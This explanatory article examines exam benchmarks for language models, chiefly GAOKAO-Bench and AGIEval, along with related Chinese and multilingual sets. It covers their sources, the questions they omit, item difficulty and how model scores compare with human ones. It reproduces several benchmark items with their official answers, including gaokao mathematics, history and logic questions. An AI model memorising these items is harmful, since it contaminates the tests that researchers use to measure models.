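# Exam benchmarks for language models, GAOKAO-Bench and AGIEval among them, and whether their difficulty matches what ordinary people know

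## What exam benchmarks are, and what exams are designed to measure

An exam benchmark is a fixed set of questions from exams written for people, which researchers use to score language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. They take questions from school, university entrance or professional exams, give them to a model, and check its answers against the official ones. Two of the best known benchmarks date from 2023. GAOKAO-Bench consists of questions from the gaokao, China's university entrance exam. AGIEval combines gaokao questions with others from American admissions tests, mathematics competitions, and Chinese law and civil service exams.

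This question comes from the gaokao mathematics paper for science students. Given the complex number z = −1 + √3i, find z/(zz̄ − 1), where z̄ is the conjugate of z (z with the sign of its imaginary part reversed). The options are A, −1 + √3i; B, −1 − √3i; C, −1/3 + (√3/3)i; and D, −1/3 − (√3/3)i. In the official solution, multiplying z by its conjugate gives 1 + 3 = 4, subtracting 1 leaves 3, and dividing z by 3 gives option C.

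Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Performance of Large Language Models on GAOKAO Benchmark*, gave multiple-choice Gaokao questions to GPT-4, ChatGPT and several other models, with no worked examples beforehand. Each model had to write out its reasoning and then its answer, but only the answer was marked, as it is when pupils fill in a multiple-choice sheet. A correct answer therefore earned full marks even if the reasoning was nonsense, and a good derivation earned nothing if a slip in the last line led to the wrong answer.

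Few people need a chatbot to divide complex numbers, so a model's exam score has to be useful for something else. Zhang and colleagues use it to compare models with people in a way readers can grasp at once, since anyone who has been through the Chinese school system knows roughly what a gaokao score means. In *AGIEval*, Zhong, Cui and colleagues (2023) make a larger claim. They describe their exams as "intended for general human test-takers", and argue that because millions sit them every year, the exams set officially recognised standards for human-level ability. This argument depends heavily on how general the test-takers are. They report that about 12 million people a year take the gaokao, 1.7 million the SAT (the American university admissions test), 820,000 the Chinese lawyers' qualifying exam and 170,000 the American law school admission test. The people who sit an exam, known as its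 examinee population, are applicants, and they may differ a good deal from adults at large.

### Objective and subjective questions

The complex-number item is an objective question, which a person or program can mark just by comparing the answer with a key. Subjective questions, such as essays, proofs and worked solutions, need someone to judge the answer.

One geography question in GAOKAO-Bench describes the Fengyan terraces in Shaanxi province, some 800 hectares of Qing-dynasty rice terraces with old houses, forts and temples, which the local authorities run as an open-air "ecological museum". Candidates have to propose ways to protect the site while tourists visit it. ChatGPT's answer gave four: manage visitors and put up warning signs, install educational boards, limit visitor numbers, and build carefully sited car parks and lavatories. The marking scheme allows ten marks for any three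 points from a list. GPT-4-turbo, which Zhang and colleagues tried out as a marker, gave the four measures three, three, two and two marks, for a total of ten. It accepted the car parks as a match for a point about new buildings blending in with the scenery, which a stricter marker might well have refused. The answer could still have earned full marks on the other three measures, but two markers could easily score a question like this differently.

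Officials have been steering the gaokao towards practical settings of this sort. People's Daily's *12.9 mln Chinese take 2026 college entrance exam to chase dreams* (2026) describes a shift from memorised formulas to observation and problem-solving in real-life contexts. But a question set in a real-life context can still require more than everyday knowledge. The marking scheme for the terraces question includes assessing the site's "environmental capacity", a term from geography courses.

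Leaving out subjective questions removes more of the exam in some subjects than in others. In the marking scheme that Zhang and colleagues use, objective questions carry 105 of the 150 marks in English but only 45 of the 150 in Chinese. Across all six subjects, they carry 331 of the 750 marks in the science stream and 350 of 750 in the humanities stream. Zhong and colleagues removed every subjective question from AGIEval because, they argued, scoring them consistently would take human experts. An AGIEval score on the Chinese exam therefore covers only the kinds of question that carry less than a third of the marks in the real exam. The two benchmarks also classify fill-in-the-blank mathematics questions differently, as subjective in GAOKAO-Bench and objective in AGIEval.

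### The gaokao

Xinhua's *12.9 mln Chinese students to participate in annual college entrance exam* (2026) reported that China's education ministry expected 12.9 million candidates for the June 2026 gaokao, down from 13.35 million the year before. Most are in their last year of senior high school. Provinces and large municipalities run the exam under central direction. In the south-western municipality of Chongqing, for example, 重庆市教育委员会's *关于印发重庆市2026年普通高等学校招生工作实施办法的通知* (2026) allows high-school graduates and other adults with an equivalent education to take the exam, but excludes current university students and pupils who are not yet in their final year.

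Every gaokao candidate takes Chinese, mathematics and a foreign language, each worth 150 marks. Candidates also take either physics or history, and two subjects from politics, geography, chemistry and biology. These three subjects are worth 100 marks each, which brings the total to 750. The questions in GAOKAO-Bench come from 2010 to 2022 and follow an older system, in which candidates chose a science or a humanities stream, but the total was the same.

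Chongqing uses total scores to rank candidates for admission, not just to establish who is good enough. It sets minimum scores based on candidates' results and the number of places available, so the minimums change with the competition. For most courses, the authorities then go down the list of candidates in order of score and match each one with the highest available choice on that candidate's form. If two candidates have equal totals, the rules compare, in order, their combined marks in Chinese and mathematics, the higher of those two marks, the foreign language mark, the physics or history mark, the higher mark from the two remaining subjects, and the mark in the last subject.

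For most high-school pupils, the gaokao score is the main basis of university entry, or even the only one, according to 刘 (2018), *中国高考制度与新高考改革*, a survey of the system by the historian of education Liu Haifeng. Jiang, Kim and colleagues (2019), in *Premises and Challenges of High-Stakes Examinations*, call the gaokao the only measure that Chinese universities use. That is slightly too strong, because Chongqing adds between 5 and 20 marks for certain groups, such as the children of people whom the state has declared martyrs, and some courses require interviews or fitness tests. Competition is fiercest for places at prestigious universities. Jiang and colleagues cite figures for 2016, when about 9.4 million people sat the exam and roughly 600,000 could hope for such a place.

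### Exams that rank and exams that certify

The gaokao is designed to rank candidates. China's national syllabus, 教育部考试中心's *2018年普通高等学校招生全国统一考试大纲（总纲）*, defines it as a selection examination, which must therefore have "necessary discrimination" and "appropriate difficulty". Discrimination here means how well a question separates stronger candidates from weaker ones.

An exam meant to rank candidates needs questions that many of them miss. Among 100 candidates there are 4,950 possible pairs, and a question separates a pair when one candidate answers it correctly and the other does not. A question that 50 candidates answer correctly separates 50 × 50 = 2,500 pairs, while one that 98 answer correctly separates only 98 × 2 = 196. A question that everybody answers correctly separates none, however important the knowledge it tests. An examiner who must rank pupils with a two-hour exam therefore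 has good reason to include few such questions or none.

The SAT also ranks people, but it matters less for admission. Jiang and colleagues describe it as one requirement among several for American universities, and ACT (2026), which runs a rival admissions test, writes of "a test-optional world", in which many applicants need not submit a score. The SAT is also narrower. AGIEval takes only English and mathematics from it, but eight subjects from the gaokao.

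Other exams certify that a candidate has reached a minimum standard. China has one of these alongside the gaokao, for the same pupils and often in the same subjects. A glossary by the city government of Yinchuan, 银川市人民政府's *名词解释*, explains that results in the "qualifying" exam are the main basis for graduating from high school, while results in the "selective" exam count towards the total for university entry. Guangdong province's rules for one sitting of the qualifying exam, 广东省教育考试院's *2024年第二次广东省普通高中学业水平合格性考试实施细则*, describe a test of how far pupils have met the nationally required standard. Each subject takes an hour, all the questions are multiple choice, and no more than 2% of candidates may fail. That cap is a little odd, since a fixed standard ought to allow any number of candidates to fail. Pupils must pass the qualifying paper in a subject before sitting the selective one, so gaokao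 physics candidates in Guangdong have already passed a test of basic school physics, and the examiners can set questions that assume this knowledge.

Licensing exams also certify that candidates meet a minimum standard, though that standard can be high. In China, people must pass the legal qualification exam to practise as a lawyer, judge or prosecutor, and only about 10 to 15% of candidates have passed each year since its current form began in 2018. The standard is based on what a lawyer needs to know, so someone who fails may still have a good grasp of the law as it affects ordinary life.

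When interpreting a benchmark score, the purpose of the source exam matters as much as its subject. A gaokao paper samples the school curriculum and is designed to separate stronger from weaker students who have just spent three years studying it. It isn't designed to measure what those students will remember at forty or what their parents know now.

### Difficult for whom?

Item difficulty is how hard an item is for a stated population. The simplest measure is the share of that population who answer correctly or, for an item worth several marks, the scoring rate, which is marks gained divided by marks available. A higher figure therefore means an easier item. Nanjing Medical University (南京医科大学) uses this measure in the rules for its own course exams. It asks examiners to aim for an average difficulty of 0.7 to 0.8, with half the questions easy, a fifth hard, and no more than 15% of students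 failing. Those targets are sensible for checking whether students have learned a course. An exam that had to pick out the top few per cent of millions of candidates would need more hard questions to distinguish among the strongest.

The weakness of the scoring rate is that it depends on the pupils as well as the question. 张 and 闫 make this criticism in *高考数学全国卷(二)试题难度趋势分析*, a study of gaokao mathematics papers from 2011 to 2016, arguing that the rate varies with how well pupils have learned the material, conditions in the exam room and their state of mind. They instead use a method that rates the questions themselves on five factors, including context and computation. For each factor, the method gives every question a weight based on its level of demand, then averages the weights across all the questions. The result doesn't depend on who sat the paper, but it does depend on which factors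 and weights the scholars chose. A question rated as demanding may also be easy for pupils who have practised it many times.

A statistical approach keeps the real answers but separates the person from the item. The Rasch model, after the Danish mathematician Georg Rasch, gives each person an ability θ and each item a difficulty b on the same scale, and makes the chance P of a correct answer depend only on the gap between them:

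P = e^(θ−b) / (1 + e^(θ−b))

It is an item response theory model, a type that estimates test-takers' abilities and items' difficulties together from a table of each test-taker's answers to each item. A higher b means a harder item, whereas a higher scoring rate means an easier one.

Suppose an item has difficulty b = 1, and a pupil in the final year of school has ability θ = 1. The gap is 0, e^0 is 1, and the pupil's chance of answering correctly is 1/2, or 50%. For an adult who left school long ago and has ability θ = −0.5 in the subject, the gap is −1.5, e^(−1.5) is about 0.223, and the chance is 0.223/1.223, or about 18%. (The abilities are invented for the example.) The item is a useful exam question for the pupil, but most adults with this ability would get it wrong. If the item were multiple-choice with four options, the adult would have a better chance, 25%, by picking at random. The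 Rasch model does not account for guessing, though some related models do.

The gaokao can also be somewhat too easy for strong pupils, even before they have finished preparing for it. Jiang and colleagues gave the 2014 national mathematics paper for science students to 637 pupils at a top-tier high school near Wuhan, a year before those pupils were due to sit the gaokao and before they had begun their final round of revision. A Rasch analysis showed that the paper needed more items of intermediate and high difficulty to match the pupils' ability. Jiang and colleagues also conclude that the exam does not distinguish well enough between low and high performers, but their sample is too narrow to support this. Pupils at one selective school are close in ability, so most tests would separate them poorly.

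An exam's reputation for being hard means little unless we know who found it hard. The Rasch model gives each item a single difficulty value, b, and so assumes that the items fall in the same order of difficulty for everyone. This may hold fairly well among pupils who have followed the same syllabus, but language models learned from very different material, so there is no obvious reason to expect it to hold for them.

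FoundaBench, a Chinese benchmark from 2024, doubts that exam benchmarks reflect what ordinary people know. A second question is whether what is hard for people is also hard for models.

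## How GAOKAO-Bench and AGIEval were built from exam papers

How well an exam benchmark reflects ordinary knowledge depends partly on which exam questions its builders kept. GAOKAO-Bench and AGIEval both convert exam papers written for people into files a program can read, and both leave out a good deal of the original material.

### From printed paper to data file

Each Chinese province has a one-character short name. A four-mark question in the 2010 gaokao history paper asked which pair of provinces took their short names from states of the Western Zhou dynasty, whose kings granted land to relatives and followers. The options were Henan and Hebei, Hunan and Hubei, Shandong and Shanxi, and Guangdong and Guangxi. The answer is Shandong and Shanxi, whose short names, Lu and Jin, were the names of Zhou states.

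Zhang and colleagues gathered the national exam papers from 2010 to 2022 as PDF files and converted them, partly with scripts and partly by hand, to JSON, a text format that labels each piece of information. They rewrote formulas in LaTeX, a typesetting notation in which √3 becomes `\sqrt{3}`, so that text-only models could process them.

An early copy of the project's notes, *GAOKAO-bench* (2023), gives the whole record for the history question: the year, the name of the paper, the question with its options, the answer, an explanation, an index number and the marks. The question text has a line break in the middle of the Chinese word for "comes from", presumably where the printed line ended. The break does no harm here, but a similar error in a formula could change the problem.

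Because the explanation is recorded, researchers can check a model's reasoning as well as the letter it chose. The explanation for this question gives the short names of all eight provinces. In the sample answer that Zhang and colleagues print, the model rules out only Guangdong and Guangxi, appeals vaguely to geography and history, and picks C. This response earns all four marks if only the final answer is graded, even though the model gave no reason for rejecting options A and B.

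### What GAOKAO-Bench contains

*GAOKAO-Bench* contains 2,811 questions, according to its GitHub repository, of which 1,781 are objective and 1,030 are subjective. The subjective questions are 218 fill-in-the-blank questions and 812 open-ended ones. The paper's table gives the same counts, though one sentence in the paper garbles them. The repository also links to a supplement with multiple-choice questions from the 2023 gaokao.

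Zhang and colleagues left out questions with pictures because most language models at the time could not process images. *GAOKAO-MM* (2024), by Zong and Qiu, who had also worked on GAOKAO-Bench, gives some idea of how many questions that removed. It contains 646 multiple-choice questions that need a picture to answer, such as a map, function graph, line chart or photograph, and they come from exam papers of 2010 to 2023.

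| Subject | Objective questions in GAOKAO-Bench | Subjective questions in GAOKAO-Bench | Picture questions in GAOKAO-MM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 85 | 181 | 16 |
| English | 285 | 49 | none |
| Mathematics (both streams) | 432 | 412 | 80 |
| Physics | 64 | 47 | 174 |
| Chemistry | 124 | 9 | 67 |
| Biology | 150 | 116 | 21 |
| Politics | 320 | 60 | 33 |
| History | 287 | not listed | 34 |
| Geography | 34 | 28 | 221 |

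A text-only gaokao has plenty of politics and history but relatively little physics. In GAOKAO-Bench and GAOKAO-MM combined, only 64 of 238 multiple-choice physics questions (27%) can be answered without a picture, compared with 287 of 321 in history (89%). These shares are approximate because GAOKAO-MM covers one more year.

GAOKAO-Bench includes only nine open-ended chemistry questions from thirteen years of papers, probably because most of the others came with diagrams. Yet when Zhang and colleagues convert a model's results into a gaokao total, those nine questions carry half the chemistry marks, the same as the 124 objective questions combined.

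The subjective column in the table adds up to 902, which is 128 short of the official total. The missing questions must all be open-ended, because the fill-in-the-blank rows in the team's breakdown add up to the full 218. The breakdown has no row for open-ended history questions, although the team reports scores for them, so history probably explains at least part of the gap. It also has no row for essays, so it is unclear whether the benchmark contains any.

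In GAOKAO-Bench, Zhang and colleagues label several types as "multi-question", which means that one entry can contain a passage and several questions about it. The 124 entries for English reading comprehension are an example. AGIEval counts each question separately and repeats the passage with it, so the totals overstate how much larger AGIEval is than GAOKAO-Bench.

### What AGIEval collected and what it reused

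AGIEval has 8,062 questions in 20 tasks, each covering one subject or skill. Zhong and colleagues kept only objective questions that a model can answer from text. The candidate numbers below are their annual figures.

| Exam | Candidates a year | Questions in AGIEval | Origin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaokao | 12 million | 2,080: mathematics 469, English 306, Chinese 246, history 243, biology 210, chemistry 207, physics 200, geography 199 | New |
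| SAT | 1.7 million | 426: mathematics 220, English 206 | New |
| Chinese civil service exam | 2 million | 1,302: 651 logic questions in Chinese and 651 in English | Reused |
| Chinese lawyers' qualifying exam | 820,000 | 2,000: legal knowledge 1,000, case analysis 1,000 | Reused |
| LSAT (American law school admission test) | 170,000 | 1,000: logical reasoning 510, reading 260, analytical reasoning 230 | Reused |
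| AMC and AIME (American school mathematics competitions) | 300,000 and 3,000 | 1,000 | Reused |
| GRE and GMAT (admission tests for graduate and business schools) | 340,000 and 150,000 | 254 | Reused |

Zhong and colleagues collected only AGIEval's gaokao and SAT questions themselves, taking them from public websites together with solutions or explanations. These make up 2,506 of the 8,062 questions, or 31%. The other 69% came from datasets that researchers had already built for testing AI systems, and those researchers had made their own selections. AGIEval has no gaokao politics questions, although politics has the most objective questions in GAOKAO-Bench after mathematics.

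The civil service questions come from *LogiQA*, for which Liu, Cui and colleagues (2020) downloaded 13,918 questions from the exam's official website. They threw out questions that did not have exactly four options, contained images or tables, referred to underlined text, or asked candidates to put sentences in order. After they removed duplicates, 8,678 questions remained. Five professional translators translated these into English, and three proofreaders sent back translations that weren't good enough.

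One of the questions requires careful reasoning but no knowledge of factories or government. It describes a factory where no one who lives in dormitory area A is a textile worker. Someone concludes that some employees in workshop B do not live in area A, and the candidate must find the missing premise. The answer is that some textile workers work in workshop B. Those workers cannot live in area A, so the conclusion follows.

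Zhong and colleagues describe the civil service exam as testing general knowledge and language skills as well as logic, but AGIEval includes only the logic questions. The general-knowledge questions might have been more useful for comparing models with ordinary adults.

AGIEval's 651 logic questions appear to be LogiQA's whole test set. Liu and colleagues put that set at 867 questions, but *Lost in the Prompt Order* (2026), a study of how the order of a prompt affects language models, also gives 651. AGIEval includes each of these logic questions in both Chinese and English, so its 8,062 questions include only about 7,400 different ones.

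For law, AGIEval draws on *JEC-QA* (Zhong, Xiao and colleagues, 2019; this Zhong is not AGIEval's first author), a dataset of questions from China's National Judicial Examination for lawyers and judges. Some of the questions may not come from official papers, since a 2024 survey, *Natural Language Processing for the Legal Domain*, traces the dataset's 26,365 questions to the exam "and related websites". *How Does NLP Benefit Legal System* (2020) gives a different total, 28,641, and explains the two question types that became separate AGIEval tasks, "knowledge-driven" and "case-analysis".

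Zhong and colleagues cut each of these types to 1,000 questions. The dataset's test set was not public, so they took the first 1,000 examples from its training set. This is weaker than random sampling, because if the file is ordered by year or topic, the first 1,000 will over-represent some years or topics. The training set was also public, which raises the risk of leakage, the presence of test questions or answers in a model's training data. The team also cut the competition mathematics, from a dataset called MATH, to 1,000 questions. Even after these cuts, law supplies a quarter of the questions in AGIEval.

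The LSAT questions come from tests given between 1991 and 2016. The analytical reasoning questions are puzzles about arranging things under rules. *Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, sorts those in the earlier LSAT dataset into ordering, grouping and allocation games. In one puzzle, eight books must go on three shelves, with at least two on each shelf and more on the bottom shelf than on the top. The top shelf must hold exactly two, because three there would require at least four on the bottom and two in the middle, or nine books in all.

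The 254 questions that AGIEval lists under the GRE and GMAT have the weakest claim to be exam questions. They come from AQuA-RAT, a dataset of about 100,000 algebra problems. According to *Program Induction by Rationale Generation* (2017), the dataset began with 34,202 problems of the kind found in those exams, for which many websites offer examples. Paid online workers then wrote new ones. Some invented a different problem on the same topic, while others changed little more than the numbers. This may explain why *Calc-X and Calcformers* (2023) found near-duplicates in the training set for about 30% of the test questions. The questions may never have appeared on a real GRE or GMAT, so we can infer little about them from the number of people who take those exams.

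### Later corrections

Zhong and colleagues have corrected some mistakes in AGIEval. They fixed typing errors in 52 of the SAT English questions, about a quarter of the set. They later released version 1.1 in their repository, which updated the chemistry, biology and physics sets with questions from the 2023 gaokao and fixed faulty annotations in the Chinese sets. Version 1.1 left the English sets unchanged.

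Version 1.1 also gives every multiple-choice question a single correct answer. In the first version, questions in gaokao physics and Chinese law could have several, and a model had to find all of them. Four options allow 15 combinations of one or more letters, so the change raises the chance of guessing correctly from 1 in 15 to 1 in 4. It also makes scoring simpler, but the questions are less like the originals. Scores from the two versions are not strictly comparable, and the team marks results from version 1.0 with an asterisk in one of its rankings.

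The copy of AGIEval that comes with the testing tool EvalScope differs slightly from the paper. It has 269 LSAT reading questions where the paper lists 260, and 235 gaokao history questions where the paper lists 243. These differences are too small to change an overall score much.

AGIEval's documented file format also includes less information than GAOKAO-Bench's. Each record has fields for a passage, a question, the options and the answer, but none for the exam year, the marks or an explanation. A user who wants to give a hard six-mark question more weight than an easy four-mark one would have to look up the marks in the original exam paper.

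### Why the builders chose real exams

Zhang and colleagues chose the gaokao partly because readers know roughly what its scores mean. They contrast it with BIG-bench, a set of 204 tasks designed to be beyond current models. In their view, people often underestimate how hard such tasks are because they have no counterpart in real tests. They also wanted a Chinese exam because OpenAI and others had mostly used English ones, such as the SAT and GRE, and because earlier gaokao benchmarks had concentrated on the English paper. Gaokao questions are also consistent in quality and come with detailed solutions, which help researchers find where a model went wrong.

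These reasons are sensible, and most don't depend on the gaokao measuring ordinary knowledge. Chinese readers can understand a gaokao score even if they could no longer answer the questions.

Zhong and colleagues give two design principles: concentrate on "human-level cognitive tasks", which they find in official admission and qualification exams, and make the tasks relevant to the real world. They complain that earlier benchmarks consisted mostly of artificial datasets that tested simple understanding of text rather than complex reasoning.

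The second principle treats two kinds of relevance as one. An exam can greatly affect a candidate's life even if its questions resemble nothing the candidate will do afterwards. A law school applicant, for example, may have to work out how many books go on the top shelf, which few lawyers do at work. Admissions officers may still have good reason to use such a puzzle if people who solve it tend to do well at law school. That link would need separate evidence for language models, which might solve the puzzle and still handle a client's case badly.

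Zhong and colleagues also criticise MMLU, a widely used benchmark with multiple-choice questions on many academic subjects. They accept that it moved towards testing models on what people learn, but object that it covers only English and that its builders did not state clearly where the questions came from, so nobody can tell whether the sources were of professional quality.

AGIEval does better on language, but its advantage on sources is smaller than the criticism implies. Its gaokao and SAT questions also came from public websites, although the original exams are at least identifiable. Paid online writers wrote some of the algebra problems, and some of the law questions may come from sites other than the exam's own. A user who wants questions from official papers would do best to look at AGIEval's results task by task and exclude the algebra.

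### Exams taken by millions and "human-level" ability

The argument that official exams provide a human standard has some merit. Gaokao setters reportedly work in isolation for about two months and try their questions out on recruited students, taking far more care than goes into most benchmark questions. Large numbers of candidates then attempt the paper in earnest, so examiners know how hard it was for them, whereas a researcher who makes up a question can only guess its difficulty.

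Even a large group of examinees may not resemble the population. If twice as many people took the gaokao because more pupils stayed on at school, we might learn more about young people from the average score, but we would still learn little about older people. A survey of a few thousand randomly chosen adults would be a better guide to what adults know.

According to figures in Zhong and colleagues' AGIEval paper, only the gaokao, the SAT and the civil service exam have more than a million candidates a year. The benchmark's other exams supply 4,254 of its 8,062 questions, or 53%. The smallest is the AIME, a competition with about 3,000 entrants a year.

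The "officially recognised standards" are also a problem. The gaokao ranks candidates, and no official has declared 500 out of 750 to be the human level. The lawyers' exam does certify a standard, but most people could not meet it.

Someone who matched the typical candidate on all 20 tasks would have to be a well-prepared Chinese school-leaver, an American law school applicant, a qualified or nearly qualified Chinese lawyer and a keen young mathematician. Hardly anyone is all four, so an average over all the tasks doesn't describe any actual group of people, though it may still be useful for comparing models.

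Zhong and colleagues concede part of this. They call their human figures a useful approximation but add that the figures "do not fully represent the range of skills and knowledge" of test-takers. That caveat concerns only the people who sat the exams. Even more careful estimates of their scores would not represent everyone else.

If a model matches typical candidates on a set of physics questions, the safer conclusion is that it has reached the level of people who prepared for that exam, on questions of that kind. This is still informative, and it may be just what a developer wants to know about a model meant to help pupils with physics.

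### What disappears with essays, pictures and worked solutions

Even the narrower claim assumes that the benchmark still resembles the exam. Under GAOKAO-Bench's marking scheme, dropping subjective questions removes most of the marks in Chinese, biology (63 of 90) and physics (66 of 110). AGIEval loses a little less in mathematics, where it keeps 118 fill-in-the-blank questions.

The dropped questions can also be harder for models than those that remain. Zhang and colleagues tested GPT-3.5 Turbo, a model behind ChatGPT at the time, and it scored much lower on subjective questions than on objective ones in mathematics, physics, chemistry and biology. In the other subjects, it scored about the same on both types. They suggest that the subjective science questions need more calculation and reasoning. The March 2023 version of GPT-4 scored 53.7% on the objective questions in science-stream mathematics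 but only 24.1% on the subjective ones.

Guessing explains some of that difference, but probably not all of it. Suppose a model can solve a fraction k of four-option questions and guesses the rest at random. Its expected score is k + (1 − k)/4, and setting this equal to 0.537 gives k ≈ 0.38. That is still well above 24.1%, even though markers can give partial marks for an incomplete solution. Anyone who saw only the multiple-choice score would have overestimated GPT-4's mathematical ability. Current models are far stronger, but a benchmark that keeps the questions that are easiest to mark can still lead to the same kind of error.

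Leaving out essays and worked solutions removes the evidence that someone can plan and sustain a piece of writing, or build an argument without four options to choose from. Examiners and employers value both abilities.

Zong and Qiu found 221 multiple-choice geography questions that need an image, and Liu and colleagues removed the civil service questions with images or tables. Reading a map or a chart is one of the few skills in these exams that adults keep using. Text-only benchmarks leave such questions out, which may make them less like everyday life than the exams themselves.

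## Benchmarks from other exams and school levels

The gaokao comes at the end of school, and most of the other exams in AGIEval come then or later. GAOKAO-Bench and AGIEval therefore don't measure how well a model does schoolwork for ten-year-olds, which most adults could once do. Several other exam benchmarks include questions from earlier school years, and one includes subjects that people learn outside school. Most of them label a question's difficulty by the school stage it comes from rather than by how many people answer it correctly.

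### Where the questions and their labels come from

*C-Eval* (Huang, Bai and colleagues, 2023) contains 13,948 Chinese multiple-choice questions in 52 subjects, sorted into "four difficulty levels": middle school, high school, college and professional. The college level ranges from advanced mathematics to sports science, and the professional level covers twelve qualifications, including those for physicians, tax accountants and tour guides. These two levels supply 78% of the questions, so C-Eval mostly tests specialist knowledge.

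Huang and colleagues avoided official national exams, whose questions circulate widely online, to lower the risk of leakage. They mostly used mock exams and local school papers, along with some university papers that students had shared. But there is no national record of how candidates did on a mock question from a single high school, so its school stage is the only guide to its difficulty.

Hou, Ao and colleagues (2024) made the same choice in *E-EVAL*. They took its 4,351 Chinese primary, middle and high school questions from homework, practice questions and mock exams. They included primary school because other Chinese benchmarks had often overlooked it.

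*M3Exam* (Zhang, Aljunied and colleagues, 2023) did use official exams. Its 12,317 questions are in nine languages and come from three stages of schooling, and about 23% can't be answered without a picture. Its main findings are about language and pictures. Even GPT-4 struggled in languages that have little training text or don't use the Latin alphabet.

CMMLU, another Chinese benchmark from 2023, mixes school and university subjects with everyday ones such as food culture and driving rules. Xiezhi, also from 2023, is far bigger and sorts its questions by academic discipline. According to FoundaBench, Xiezhi has no grade labels. GAOKAO-MM, Zong and Qiu's set of picture questions, comes entirely from the gaokao, so all its questions are from the same school stage.

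| Benchmark | Questions | Source | Levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| C-Eval | 13,948 | Mostly Chinese mock exams and local papers | Middle school (1,409), high school (1,594), college (6,249), professional (4,696) |
| CMMLU | 11,528 | Chinese exams and other test material | Primary school to professional, plus everyday subjects with no stage |
| Xiezhi | 249,587 | Chinese exams and academic texts | No grade labels |
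| E-EVAL | 4,351 | Chinese homework, practice questions and mock exams | Primary school (537), middle school (1,589), high school (2,225) |
| M3Exam | 12,317 | Official exams in nine languages | Three school stages |
| GAOKAO-MM | 646 | Gaokao papers, 2010 to 2023 | University entrance only |

The everyday subjects in CMMLU show one limit of stage labels. People learn driving rules when they want a licence, at eighteen or at forty, and they learn about food mostly at home. A question about what to eat at a festival has no school stage, even if nearly every adult in the country could answer it. A benchmark that takes its questions only from school stages therefore tends to miss this kind of knowledge.

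### Are primary-school questions easier for models?

Hou and colleagues tested 15 models on E-EVAL, both with and without worked examples in the prompt. Their results date from January 2024, and current models are far stronger. All 15 models did worst on the high-school questions, but their primary-school and middle-school scores were much closer to each other. Seven models scored higher on middle-school questions than on primary-school ones, seven scored lower, and one scored the same. The four best models, all Chinese, did better on the middle-school questions than on the primary-school ones, which Hou and colleagues call "highly counterintuitive".

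Part of the explanation is that the stages cover different subjects. The leading models did well in history, geography, politics and biology, which are included in the middle-school questions but not the primary-school ones. Only Chinese, mathematics and English appear at all three stages. The table below compares accuracy on all subjects with the simple average of accuracy on those three, calculated from Hou and colleagues' results by subject.

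| Model (% correct) | Primary, all subjects | Middle, all subjects | High, all subjects | Primary, shared subjects | Middle, shared subjects | High, shared subjects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-72B-Chat (Alibaba) | 89.3 | 93.1 | 85.6 | 87.5 | 89.7 | 79.8 |
| Ernie-Bot 4.0 (Baidu) | 87.3 | 89.6 | 82.1 | 85.0 | 85.4 | 77.1 |
| Yi-34B-Chat (01.AI) | 79.6 | 83.1 | 71.7 | 76.7 | 76.3 | 59.4 |
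| GPT-4 (OpenAI) | 81.9 | 76.8 | 63.5 | 78.7 | 70.1 | 55.6 |
| ChatGLM3-6B (Tsinghua) | 60.0 | 65.0 | 51.8 | 50.9 | 52.7 | 42.5 |

(The 63.5 for GPT-4 is the average of its three high-school scores under different prompts. The paper's own summary gives 70.6, which is also GPT-4's overall average and is probably a copying slip.)

When the subjects are the same, the advantage of middle-school questions shrinks from 3.8 points to about 2 for Qwen and from 2.3 to about half a point for Ernie-Bot 4.0, and it disappears for Yi-34B. GPT-4's accuracy in Chinese falls as the school level rises, as one would expect of a person, from 73.2% at primary school to 55.8% at middle school and 40.5% at high school.

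Most of Qwen's remaining gap comes from mathematics, where it averaged 77.7% on the primary-school questions and 84.1% on the middle-school ones. But the test set has only 102 primary-school and 172 middle-school mathematics questions, so the standard error of the difference is about 5 points, and a gap of 6 could easily be chance. Without worked examples in the prompt, the gap was only 1.4 points. Qwen's fall to 58.2% on high-school mathematics is much too large to explain by chance.

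Hou and colleagues suspect that developers trained their models on secondary-school and university material and neglected the simplest knowledge, assuming models would pick it up automatically. This is possible, but they did not examine training data, and the difference between the two lower stages is too small to need a special explanation.

They do give one example, which asks who ran fastest in a race. Ding Ding took 106 seconds, Qiang Qiang 1 minute 15 seconds, Ming Ming 92 seconds and Qi Qi 1 minute 50 seconds. Most adults would correctly choose Qiang Qiang, who took 75 seconds, but the top three models all chose Ming Ming.

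For contrast, Hou and colleagues show a high-school question that the same three models answered correctly. The task was to order log₀.₃ 0.4, log₃ 4 and the cube root of 4, which are about 0.76, 1.26 and 1.59. All three models made errors in their working. Qwen gave the cube root of 4 as 2, while Ernie-Bot 4.0 and Yi-34B gave the first logarithm as negative. These errors did not change the order, so the example is weak evidence that the models had mastered harder material while failing at easier material.

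Beyond middle school, C-Eval questions from higher levels of education are not reliably harder. When Huang and colleagues' results are averaged across the subjects at each level, GPT-4 scored 80.7% at middle-school level, 60.5% at high-school level, 66.3% at college level and 62.2% at professional level. ChatGPT also did better on the college questions (51.3%) than on the high-school ones (43.9%). GPT-4 scored 84.5% on the teacher qualification questions and 75.6% on the physician qualification questions, but only 41.0% on high-school mathematics.

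Huang and colleagues picked eight especially demanding subjects for a smaller benchmark, C-Eval Hard. Three of them are high-school mathematics, physics and chemistry, and none is from the professional level.

The order of these levels makes sense up to the end of school, since pupils need middle-school algebra before they can do high-school algebra. After that, people specialise, so the fire engineers' exam, on which GPT-4 scored 45.0%, covers a different subject from college economics rather than a more advanced level of it. Most people would struggle with both because they have never studied either.

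### Pictures and younger pupils

Tests with pictures also give mixed results. *MathVista* (2023) compares models with people on mathematical questions that involve images. People's scores fell as the school level rose, as expected, from 70.4% on elementary-school questions to 58.2% on high-school ones and 52.6% on college ones. The leading models did best on the high-school questions. GPT-4V, a version of GPT-4 that accepts images, beat people on those questions with 61.8%, but it was furthest behind them on the elementary-school ones.

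*M3Kang* (2026) found a larger reversal using problems from the Kangaroo mathematics contest, which sets separate papers for different school ages. In languages with plenty of training text, the Chinese model Kimi-Thinking-2506, from mid-2025, ranked above the 94th percentile of human contestants on levels 3 to 6, but only above the 44th on the lower levels. Other models showed the same pattern.

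A model's percentile depends on the other contestants' results as well as its own. If older pupils get fewer of their own questions right, a model with the same accuracy at every level will rank higher among them. Pictures also matter because the lower levels have more picture questions, and most of the models did better on those from the higher levels. *M3Kang* suggests that models trained on competition geometry can often solve such problems without using the picture. On questions without pictures, accuracy generally fell as the level rose.

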